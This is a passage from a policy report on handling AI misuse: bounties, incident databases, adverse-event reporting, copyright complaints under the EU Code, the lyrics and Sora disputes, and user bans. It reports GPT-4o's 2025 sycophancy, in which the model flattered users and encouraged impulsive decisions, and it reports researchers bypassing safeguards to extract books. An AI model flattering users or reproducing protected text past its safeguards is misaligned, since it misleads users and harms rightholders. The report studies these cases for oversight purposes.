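Under that system, the researcher with the Latin exam would file one report, and several developers could test their own models before the trick became public. A widely shared report is easier to leak, so somebody has to decide who needs the working prompt and who only needs a description.

A bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw. It encourages people to look for flaws, and its terms show which ones the company wants reported. Under a narrow bounty, a company can pay well for a method of extracting weapons information but nothing for a method of producing racist propaganda.

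Researchers also need protection, because testing a safeguard usually means making requests that the usage policy forbids, and these look just like misuse in the logs. A researcher could lose an account or face a lawsuit for work that the developer ought to welcome. A safe harbour removes most of that risk, but it has to exclude criminals who call themselves researchers after they are caught. Rules of conduct help distinguish the two, because someone who tests on their own account and reports the result promptly is easier to believe than someone who tried the method on strangers.

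The non-partisan Federation of American Scientists welcomed NIST's advice to offer safe harbours and publish a clear policy for disclosing safety flaws (Titus and Langevin, 2024, *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document*). It has separately proposed writing safe-harbour protection into law. A company's voluntary promise is weaker than a law because it binds only that company, which can withdraw it.

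### Public incident databases

Anyone can report an event to the AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI systems have caused or nearly caused harm. It encourages people to submit an event even if they doubt it qualifies. Editors then decide whether AI was sufficiently involved, and combine reports of the same event into one entry. Developers and researchers can learn from the entry, but the editors cannot make anyone fix the problem.

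The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and its annual total had stayed below 100 until 2022. The recent growth is hard to interpret. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, counted 109 entries added from February to April (Atherton, 2026), and in a later roundup he counted 148 from May to July (Atherton, 2026). Some of the entries behind this 36% rise came from working through older news coverage. One cluster came from reporting in Kosovo, and Atherton had also been searching Balkan news sources for missed cases. The delay between an event and its entry varies considerably, so the database is not a reliable early warning.

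The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents from news in several languages. It found 435 in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326 a month. The AI Incident Database, whose records are manually edited, added about 30 a month in 2025. Stanford HAI considers these records higher in quality but finds them skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases.

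Both collections depend heavily on journalists. Atherton told TIME that the press covers only some real incidents and that people submit only some of those to the database. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain attention while others lose it or come and go. A theme's share of the coverage can fall because editors have lost interest in the story, even though the harm continues.

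### Adverse event reporting

Medicine and transport have more formal ways to collect such reports. In the United States, more than 100 people died in the 1930s after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that nobody had tested for safety. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to provide evidence of safety before they sold a drug. In 1962 it also required companies to report harmful reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These reports can reveal dangers too rare to appear in a trial.

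Gailmard and colleagues propose a similar system for AI. They reviewed 21 studies of reporting systems in health, transport and digital security, and compared the design of 11 systems. The table shows four of these systems.

| System | Who reports | Protection for those who report | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA Adverse Event Reporting System | Drug manufacturers must. Health workers and patients may | A shield from civil liability for health workers who report voluntarily | The FDA |
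| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Reporting is voluntary | A shield from civil liability, and immunity from enforcement such as suspension of a flying certificate | NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration |
| Early Warning Reporting for vehicles | Manufacturers must | Reports may be anonymous | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration |
| AI Incident Database | Reporting is voluntary | No formal protection | Non-governmental organisations |

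Gailmard and colleagues propose combining compulsory and voluntary reports. The main AI developers would have to report any severe event on a short, precisely defined list. Deployers and users could report anything else. Gailmard and colleagues want the list to start small because a vague duty would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Regulators would review the list regularly and extend it as they learned more.

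A company that reported promptly and openly would be protected from punitive enforcement, unless it had been wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. Reports would go to one central point, and officials would pass each to the agency that knew the subject. An AI failure in a medical device, for instance, would go into the FDA's existing system. Outside researchers would have access to anonymised data.

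Collecting reports in one place could reveal misuse that looks insignificant to each organisation separately. Suppose ten banks each hear from three customers who transferred money after a call in a relative's cloned voice. No bank has much to investigate, but an office that receives all 30 reports might notice that the calls used the same phrases and began in the same week. It could then ask the voice-cloning companies to search their records.

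The proposal may be less useful for ordinary misuse. A single fake intimate image would probably not meet the threshold for a compulsory report, so it would enter the system only if someone reported it voluntarily. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that reports in voluntary systems can be missing or incomplete. They also accept that a narrow list could direct scarce resources towards speculative dangers, although they say existing harms such as bias are no less important.

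Governments have adopted parts of the idea. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more capacity to respond to AI incidents and a centre to share information about AI security threats. Gailmard and colleagues welcomed the plan but noted that it fell short of a full reporting system. The EU's AI Act requires companies to notify authorities of certain serious incidents. In its 2026 report, Partnership on AI found that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly involve private disclosure. Confidentiality may make companies franker with officials, but it does little to help the outside researchers whom Gailmard and colleagues wanted to include.

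### What companies disclose about their channels

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the most detailed comparison of how openly companies describe these channels. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using reports that seven companies prepared and information that the researchers gathered about the other six. Seven of the indicators concern monitoring after release:

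- whether the company runs a public bounty that covers the model;
- whether it explains how outsiders can disclose flaws;
- whether it publishes its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers;
- whether it discloses major security incidents;
- whether it discloses misuse incidents;
- whether it coordinates evaluation with governments;
- whether it offers a way to submit feedback and summarises what it receives.

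The companies met 43% of these on average.

| Indicators met, out of seven | Companies |
|---|---|
| 7 | IBM |
| 6 | Writer |
| 5 | AI21 Labs, OpenAI |
| 4 | Amazon, Anthropic |
| 3 | Google, Mistral |
| 2 | Meta |
| 0 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, xAI |

Small differences in score mean little. For example, OpenAI earned the bounty point because it published detailed terms, while Anthropic missed it because it left out important ones. But the four lowest-scoring companies received no credit for a bounty, a disclosure process or a policy on suing researchers, so someone who found a dangerous flaw in one of their models would have had little idea what to expect.

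How the researchers gathered the information also affects the scores. The seven companies that wrote their own reports met 65% of the monitoring indicators between them. The other six, which included all four companies that scored zero, met 17%. Companies that take part may well be more open in general, but they can also disclose things that an outsider would struggle to find.

A high score shows that a company has published its arrangements, but not that they work. As worded, none of the seven indicators measures how quickly the company answers a report or whether its response fixes the problem. The scores date from 2025, and companies may have changed their policies since. In April 2026, Partnership on AI still found only moderate progress among leading providers on reporting incidents and policy violations, and limited progress among the rest.

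### Why reports go missing or mislead

The number of reports depends on how many people use a system, how often it harms them and how many of them bother to report it:

reports = uses × share of uses that cause harm × share of harms that someone reports

A developer that knows only the number of reports cannot tell which of the other quantities has changed. Suppose one model receives 40 reports from 100 million uses and another receives 10 from 1 million. The second has a quarter as many reports but 25 times as many per use. Even these rates aren't comparable if the second model has a better report button. Gailmard and colleagues list missing usage figures as one of the main limits of their own proposal.

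People and businesses also have to recognise a harm before they can report it. In a survey by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, only 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2025, the same share as in 2024. Incidents may be rare at most firms, or may go unnoticed. Among the organisations that did report incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The share of organisations that called their response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%.

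Some incidents go unreported out of fear. Gailmard and colleagues point out that a company that admits to an incident may attract lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity, while a competitor that stays silent avoids them. Victims may have their own reasons not to report. For example, a woman who wants an intimate deepfake removed may not want to send it to more strangers.

If 500 people report the same viral image, the company has one case to investigate and 500 messages to sort. Staff should group the duplicates but keep the count, because it shows how far the image has spread. Malicious reports are harder to deal with. Political opponents could agree to report a campaigner's account, and a system that suspended accounts after a fixed number of complaints would suspend it. Checking the logs before acting prevents most of these wrongful suspensions. Giving more weight to people whose earlier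 reports proved accurate also helps, but that is difficult if reports are anonymous, and anonymity persuades some frightened people to come forward.

### When users approve of the wrong behaviour

Feedback can mislead a developer even when it is honest. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This was a fault in the model rather than misuse, but it shows the risk of treating approval as a measure of safety. People who misuse a model will also approve of answers that help them.

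OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose the model's reward combines two scores:

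reward = (1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × user approval

Here *w* is the weight given to user approval. An honest answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If *w* is 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer wins whenever *w* is above one third. These numbers are invented, and the real system used many more signals.

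OpenAI's checks before launch also relied on users' approval. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

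OpenAI corrected the fault about four days after the rollout ended. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and spent the next two days watching early usage and feedback. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. User feedback had helped cause the fault, but it was also one of the signals OpenAI was watching when it recognised the problem. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

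OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the ratings were good. It also promised to announce updates it considered minor. It had not announced this one in advance, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

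## Complaints from rightholders about copyright and likeness

A rightholder is a person or organization that holds copyright in a work or legal rights in a name, face or voice. Rightholders have more leverage over a developer than most other complainants because they can sue. They complain about three different things, and a correction that settles one complaint may not help with another.

### Training, copying and imitation

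A novelist who learns that a developer trained a model on her book can object even if the model never repeats a sentence of it. A filter on the model's answers won't help her, because the copying she objects to happened before release. She needs payment, a licence or a promise to leave the book out of future training. Her complaint is about the developer's conduct rather than misuse of the model, but it can end up in the same lawsuit as complaints about what users produce.

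One large complaint about training data ended in a financial settlement. According to BakerHostetler's *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US court held that Anthropic's training on copyrighted books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion for its past use of pirated books, which is $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works, according to Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025). Statutory damages could have been from $750 to $30,000 a work, and more for wilful infringement.

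Other rightholders complain because a model reproduces their work, for example by printing the full lyrics of a song. Sometimes the user asked for the lyrics, but the model may also produce them in answer to a different request, which is closer to a fault than to misuse. The developer can put safeguards on the output without resolving the argument about training.

People can also use a model to make something new with a protected character, a real face or a familiar voice. A new video of Pikachu need not match a single frame of any existing film, so a filter that looks for copies can miss it. The developer has to recognise who is in the video and know whether the owner or the person has agreed. (Intimate images of real people may break other laws as well.)

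| Complaint | What can correct it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trained a model on a work | Payment, a licence, or leaving the work out of future training | The released model has still learned from the work |
| A model reproduces a work | Safeguards that stop the output | The model may still hold the text in its parameters |
| Users make new material with a character, face or voice | Blocks, consent rules and removal of published material | Copies on other companies' websites |

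### The complaint procedure in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published in final form on 10 July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they have one. Three of the five measures in its copyright chapter cover the policy itself and the collection of training data. Measure 1.4 covers outputs, and Measure 1.5 covers complaints.

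Under Measure 1.4, a signatory commits to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" that prevent its model from reproducing protected training content in ways that infringe copyright. It must also prohibit infringing uses in its usage policy. A developer that releases a model under an open-source licence only has to warn users of the prohibition in the documentation. The measure applies whether the signatory builds its own product or supplies the model to another company, so a developer can't pass the whole duty to deployers.

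Measure 1.5 requires each signatory to designate a point of contact for rightholders and make the contact details easy to find. Affected rightholders and their authorised representatives can complain electronically. These representatives include collective management organisations, which license works and collect royalties for many creators. An illustrator with no lawyer could therefore have one organisation complain to a dozen developers. Third parties, such as a fan who spots a copied drawing, have no right to complain under the measure.

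The complaint has to be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", but the measure doesn't provide a form or list the evidence required. A photographer would presumably have to identify the photograph, show that she holds the rights in it, and attach the output with its date and the name of the model. A message saying only that the model steals art would probably not meet the standard.

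The signatory must then act diligently, in a non-arbitrary manner and within a reasonable time, though the Code gives no number of days. A signatory may decline to act if the complaint is manifestly unfounded, or if it has already responded to an identical complaint by the same rightholder. This exception for repeats is narrow enough that it doesn't cover a second photographer with the same grievance. It presumably doesn't cover the first photographer either if she returns with new evidence, because her complaint would no longer be identical.

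The photographer can complain that a company breached the Code's commitments, but the chapter leaves the question of infringement to the courts of the member states and, ultimately, the EU's Court of Justice. Even if she shows that a model copied her picture, her complaint under Measure 1.5 might be rejected because the company's safeguards were appropriate and proportionate, though they failed once. A company could also keep every commitment and still lose in court. The complaint procedure doesn't affect her right to sue. It is less useful to an actor whose voice someone has cloned, because the chapter covers only copyright and related rights, which usually don't protect a voice by itself.

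Signatories have started to compare how they do this. They met the European Commission on 13 March 2026 to discuss copyright, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances AI copyright safeguards through GPAI taskforce discussions*. They discussed ways to reduce the risk of infringing outputs during data selection, training and deployment. One approach combined training on licensed content with an attribution system, which looks for similarities between an output and its source material and could support payments to creators. They also discussed accessible and timely complaint procedures, though "timely", like "reasonable", is vague. On 17 July, the EU's AI Office reviewed the duty to tell rightholders about the programs that collect training data from the web, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). That information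 is more useful for complaints about training than about outputs.

### Objections to the Code

Rightholders objected to the Code before it was finished. The Swedish organisation Rights Alliance argued in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* (2025) that the third draft, which appeared in March 2025, restricted complaints. It said earlier drafts had required a single point of contact so that complaints could reach companies "directly and swiftly", but the third required only a contact point and accessible information about it. A coalition of authors, performers and other rightholders said in STM's *Joint statement on the third draft* that it could not support the draft.

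The final text improved rightholders' position by adding a duty to respond to complaints within a reasonable time. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the third draft contained no express commitment to act on complaints. The firm also notes that the Commission was lenient on enforcement and would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they had not implemented all of them immediately after signing.

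Despite the late gain, 40 organisations representing musicians, writers, actors, film producers, news publishers and others rejected the Code and two related documents on 30 July 2025. IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) called the outcome a "missed opportunity" and asked the Commission to revisit it. Their main objection was that developers had trained models on their work without a licence, and a better complaints process can't fix that. In a resolution of 10 March 2026, the European Parliament similarly found the existing EU framework insufficient for the challenges of licensing protected material for generative AI, as the European Commission (2026) acknowledged in its reply.

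COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain and users' rights, worried instead that developers would block too much. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) follows Measure 1.4 through its drafts. The first draft would have required measures against outputs that were only similar to protected works. COMMUNIA objected that AI products would then need output filters, which could threaten fundamental rights. The second draft moved the duty from the finished product to the model but still targeted similarity. The third referred instead to "memorisation", meaning that a model retains its training text closely enough to repeat it. The drafters later dropped this term too, because it is technical and has no legal definition.

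The final wording covers only reproduction "in an infringing manner", which in principle protects lawful quotation. In practice, a program has to apply the rule, and it cannot determine from the text alone whether a reproduction is lawful, because the same verse may be licensed on one website and infringing on another. COMMUNIA also regretted that the Code only encourages companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy. Without a published summary, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company is blocking too much or too little.

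### Song lyrics and Claude

The longest-running of three prominent corrections began on 18 October 2023, when Universal, Concord, ABKCO and other music publishers sued Anthropic over the lyrics of 500 songs. A month later, they asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. They wanted Anthropic to keep Claude from reproducing their lyrics and to stop using unauthorised copies in training. The case moved from Tennessee to California before any judge ruled on the request.

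Anthropic had meanwhile added safeguards, which the parties call guardrails. The two sides agreed to keep them in place, and Judge Eumi Lee approved the agreement on 2 January 2025, more than 14 months after the lawsuit began. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) sets out the terms:

- Anthropic keeps the guardrails on its current models and applies consistent ones to new models and products. It may change them as long as it does not materially reduce their effectiveness.
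- The publishers may notify Anthropic in writing, at any time during the lawsuit, that the guardrails are failing to stop their lyrics.
- Anthropic must investigate quickly, and the publishers must cooperate in good faith.
- Anthropic must finally reply in detail, stating when and how it will fix the problem, or state clearly that it does not intend to.

The court can enforce all of these terms, and the publishers can ask it to step in urgently. The terms are much stricter than Measure 1.5, which only requires a signatory to act within a reasonable time, but they are also narrower. The notice procedure covers only these publishers' lyrics and lasts only as long as the lawsuit, so a songwriter signed to another company gains no right to a reply.

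Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved 'guardrails' in Anthropic AI dispute* quotes the publishers as saying that the agreement was "effectively acknowledging the merits of our claims", but the agreement expressly denies any admission of liability. *What Anthropic's Deal with Music Publishers Does and Doesn't Do* (Barcott, 2025) calls it a temporary truce and notes that the public still doesn't know how the guardrails work. The publishers can test Claude and complain, but without seeing the design, other developers can't copy the guardrails and outside critics can't find their faults.

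The agreement did not cover the dispute over training. In March 2025 Lee rejected the publishers' argument that training on their lyrics was causing irreparable harm to their licensing market. She wrote that they were asking her to define such a market while fair use remained unsettled, as Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters.

Improving a safeguard can also create legal risk. In a later ruling, Lee allowed claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by Claude's users to proceed. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*, she found that the publishers had adequately argued that Anthropic could have known about the infringement, partly because they alleged that the company had collected users' prompts and outputs while developing the guardrails. At this stage, a court decides only whether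 the allegations, if true, would support a claim. Even so, a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to look less closely at misuse, which would harm everyone who depends on that misuse being found.

In March 2026 the publishers asked Lee to rule in their favour on direct infringement and fair use without a trial. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), they argue that Claude gave verbatim or nearly verbatim lyrics for all 499 songs now in the case when their investigators asked directly, and that it reproduced lyrics in response to dozens of indirect requests. They say Anthropic is responsible for the copies, because blaming users would penalise some of them for copies they never requested.

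The figure "all 499" can't be read as a failure rate for the guardrails without knowing which outputs came after Anthropic added them. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that, according to the publishers, Anthropic added them only after the publishers sued. The two sides disagree less about whether Claude should print such lyrics at all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has testified that models shouldn't output copyrighted content because doing so is illegal.

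The harder argument concerns training and newly written lyrics. At a hearing on 21 October 2026, the publishers' lawyer said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics over six months and that such material could crowd the market. Anthropic's lawyer replied that training was transformative and that the publishers had identified no specific market harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Lee did not rule that day. At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. In another ruling, a federal judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei over lyrics from more than 20,000 songs but let the publishers amend them, according to Law360's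 *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

### Characters and real people in Sora 2

OpenAI reacted much faster when Hollywood complained about its video generator, Sora 2. Sora 2 launched on 30 September 2025 with an opt-out rule, under which it could use a copyrighted character unless the owner asked OpenAI to block it (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*). Users soon made videos of SpongeBob SquarePants, Pikachu and Mario, including one of SpongeBob as a dictator giving a speech.

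According to Guardian reporting republished by AllMind, copyright owners could report infringement through a copyright disputes form, but artists and studios could not opt out all their work at once. A studio with several hundred characters therefore had to name each one, for a product less than a week old. A self-employed illustrator might not have known the form existed.

On Friday 3 October, three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Sora update #1* that rightholders would get "more granular control" over characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness but with additional controls". They could specify how people used their characters, or forbid it entirely. OpenAI also planned to share revenue with owners who gave permission, according to Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners' control for Sora AI video app* (2025). Cartoon Brew fairly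 described this as a move closer to opt-in, though Altman had not yet published a rule that anyone could test.

OpenAI already treated real people differently. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* explains that, under OpenAI's policy, Sora 2 would not generate recognisable public figures without their consent, and individuals could control who made "cameos" of them. Sora still produced the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. On 20 October, OpenAI said in a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and talent agencies that it had strengthened its guardrails. A few days earlier, it had paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained of disrespectful ones. King's case exposed a gap in a consent rule, because someone has to decide who can give or refuse consent for a dead person.

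The choice between opt-in and opt-out determines whether a tool can depict characters whose owners never respond. Suppose a tool could depict 10,000 protected characters, and the owners of 1,000 of them respond to the developer's invitation. Whatever those owners decide, the other 9,000 characters are available under an opt-out rule and blocked under an opt-in rule. Opt-out therefore suits a developer that wants an engaging product in its first week, while opt-in suits owners who are slow to respond, small or unaware of the tool.

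EU copyright law uses both opt-in and opt-out defaults. According to the Code's copyright chapter, using a protected work generally requires the rightholder's prior consent, unless an exception applies. One exception lets people copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved the right. Whether this exception covers training generative AI is disputed.

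Opt-in also has a practical weakness, because the developer must still recognise a character to block it when its owner hasn't agreed. Recognising Mario is feasible, but recognising the heroine of a web comic with 300 readers is much harder, even though copyright protects her just as much. An opt-in rule may therefore work best for the companies that would have found it easiest to opt out.

The correction at first seemed to lead to licensing. Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for AI video and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. But in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, the Disney deal collapsed and no money changed hands, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Sora has been unavailable since 26 April, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024).

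An OpenAI spokesperson cited focus and growing demand for computing power, rather than misuse, as the reasons for the closure, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*. Axios notes that downloads had already fallen 45% by January. The closure still stopped new misuse of the product, but it also ended the chance to find out over several years whether the new controls worked.

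### Film studios and Seedance 2.0

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, launched its video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026 and drew the same complaints within days. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, accused it of using American works without permission on a massive scale "in a single day", according to IBC. In a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop that often precedes a lawsuit, Disney accused ByteDance of supplying Seedance with a pirated library of Disney's material.

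ByteDance answered that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards. It didn't say how, as IP Helpdesk's *Seedance 2.0 sparks backlash* (2026) notes. Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures also sent letters. On 20 February the MPA sent ByteDance a letter too, its first to a major AI firm, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

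The studios wanted clearer measures that they could verify. A promise to strengthen safeguards is almost impossible to break, because blocking one more word would fulfil it. The music publishers could hold Anthropic to account more firmly, because they could send a notice, demand a written answer and go back to the judge. ByteDance's public statement gave the studios no such procedure, so they would have had to run their own tests to learn whether anything had changed.

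The MPA also rejected the idea that users were to blame. It argued that ByteDance had trained the model on studio content without permission, released it without safeguards and itself reproduced and distributed infringing material, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for systemic infringement* (2026). If the MPA is right, banning the users who typed the prompts would be a poor remedy. Account bans and better filters would make more sense if ByteDance had shown that users were defeating reasonable safeguards. Both explanations can be true of the same video, so a developer facing a complaint should probably check for each.

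### What a block leaves behind

A developer that receives a valid complaint can block a song title or a character's name fairly quickly. Typically, a program checks the user's prompt against a list of blocked names and refuses the request if it finds a match. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model retains everything it learned from the song.

Even when a developer blocks a character's name, a user who never types it may still get the character. Someone could ask for a cheerful plumber in a red cap without thinking of Mario, and the model might draw Mario because he is the plumber who appeared most often in its training data. Blocking the name also misses translations and misspellings unless the developer lists them too. Checking the output as well as the prompt catches more, but the checker must be able to recognise the work. Removing the knowledge from the model would require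 unlearning, which is further training meant to erase particular material and has its own difficulties.

In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested whether system prompt instructions, filters that act while the model writes, and unlearning stopped a model from reproducing protected text. They also measured each method's side effects on the model's speed, general ability and knowledge of facts from the blocked works. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so if a newspaper has its article about an election blocked, a model should still be able to tell people who won.

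No method did best on every measure, which is evidence against promising a rightholder a clean removal. However, the study predates current models, so its ranking of the methods may no longer hold.

A later experiment tested commercial products with their safeguards in place. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover the text of well-known books from four hosted models. They scored how much of each book came back in long, nearly verbatim passages. The figures below are examples of what they obtained:

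| Model | Share of a book recovered, nearly verbatim | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, and the model eventually refused to continue |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table can't fairly rank the models' safeguards. A low score doesn't prove that the book is absent from a model, since the text may be there but harder to extract. The high scores are more informative because they show that a model can retain almost an entire book even when its maker has added safeguards, and that an ordinary user's failure to get the text is little evidence of what the model retains. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

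A safeguard that only a determined researcher can defeat may be enough for a novelist who objects to readers getting free copies of her book, but it won't satisfy one who objects to the book being in the model at all.

### Parody, quotation and other lawful uses

A developer could respond to leaks like these by blocking more, but people may lawfully use protected works in many ways without permission. A critic can quote a lyric in a review, and a comedian can imitate a song to make fun of it. American law treats much of this as fair use, and EU law has exceptions for quotation and parody.

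A filter can detect that an answer resembles a protected work, but not why the user wants it. Suppose a filter blocks any answer that shares 12 consecutive words with a protected lyric. It would block a critic who wants help with a review that quotes a 14-word line, but allow a copy of a 240-word song in which every twelfth word is wrong and the other 220 are right. Raising the limit to 50 words would let the critic quote the line, but it would also let anyone get the song one verse at a time.

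Parody is even harder to handle, because the audience has to recognise the target. A block on SpongeBob's name stops a child's birthday video, an insulting fake advertisement and a satire of the programme. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the dictator video was parody or just offensive, but a classifier that blocks by name does not distinguish between the two.

Judges find these distinctions difficult too. At the October hearing in the lyrics case, Lee said that AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. The publishers call such mash-ups unlicensed commercial remixes. Lee was still undecided after a full day of argument, so a developer can hardly expect a filter to settle the question in the second before an answer appears.

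A developer can reduce the damage by allowing short quotations, having a person review doubtful cases and letting users appeal, but it has little financial reason to do so. A studio may sue for a large sum if the model reproduces its character, while a parodist who gets a refusal will probably give up. Measure 1.5 doesn't correct that imbalance, because it provides for complaints only from rightholders and their representatives.

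## Banning users, revising the rules and warning others

When a developer confirms that someone is misusing a hosted model, the quickest fix is usually to act against that person rather than change the model. Staff can close an account within minutes. They can also restrict some abilities to vetted users, revise the rules, or warn another company or the police. None of these measures stops people who run a downloaded copy of a model on their own machines.

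### From a warning to a ban

Graduated enforcement means starting with a mild penalty and moving to harsher ones if the misuse continues. Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers, gives the example of a user whose requests a filter keeps blocking. The provider might flag that user as high-risk and then send a warning, reduce their access for a while or ban them. A provider can also use identity checks and suspensions:

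| Step | What it does | When it is useful | How an offender gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells the user which rule they broke | The user may not have known the rule | Rewords the requests |
| Rate limit | Caps the number of requests | The harm depends on volume, as with spam | Spreads the work over many accounts |
| Identity check | Demands proof of who the user is | The account looks fake or linked to others | Borrows or steals an identity |
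| Suspension | Closes the account while staff investigate | The case is serious but uncertain | Opens another account |
| Ban | Closes the account for good | Staff have confirmed serious misuse | Opens another account or changes provider |

Mistakes do more harm towards the bottom of the table. A student who gets a mistaken warning loses a minute, but a small firm that runs its customer service on the model could lose a week's income to a mistaken suspension. But warnings also show real offenders which requests the company notices.

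Developers may skip the early steps when the misuse is serious. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out a "zero-tolerance policy" for using its tools to assist violence. Trained reviewers can dismiss a flagged case, send it for further review or decide that the user has broken the rules. If the offence warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

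### Appeals

OpenAI lets banned users appeal and reviews their appeals, but the post gives no figures for how many succeed. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has totals for government data requests and child-safety reports, but none for bans, appeals or reversals. Readers can't tell from these two pages how many people OpenAI bans or how often it bans someone by mistake.

Appeal figures could mislead readers about how many bans were mistaken, even if every developer published them. Suppose a company bans 100,000 accounts and 5,000 of those bans are mistakes. Reviewers reinstate 800 of the 1,000 wrongly banned users who appeal, and reject appeals from another 3,000 users who did break the rules. The company could truthfully report that it reversed 0.8% of its bans, or that 20% of appeals succeeded, but neither figure shows that 5% of the bans were mistakes.

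Many wrongly banned people won't appeal, especially if they can quickly open an account with a competitor. A company would learn more from having fresh reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans, including uncontested ones, than from appeals alone.

### Abilities reserved for vetted users

Banning people one at a time works poorly when an ability is useful to both attackers and defenders. A developer can instead offer tiered access, giving vetted organisations abilities that it withholds from the public. Anthropic did this with two versions of one model in November 2026, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

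Access tiers let a developer respond to new misuse without taking an ability away from everyone. If criminals start using a public model to break into hospital networks, the developer can block that kind of work for the public but keep it available to the security firms that protect hospitals.

The separation depends on both the safeguards and the vetting. Because Fable and Mythos share a model, someone who defeats Fable's safeguards may reach much of what Mythos offers. Vetting also examines an organisation at only one moment, and an employee may later misuse the access or a thief may steal a key. A vetted customer could also pass its access on to others, much as the virologists' platform did with Claude.

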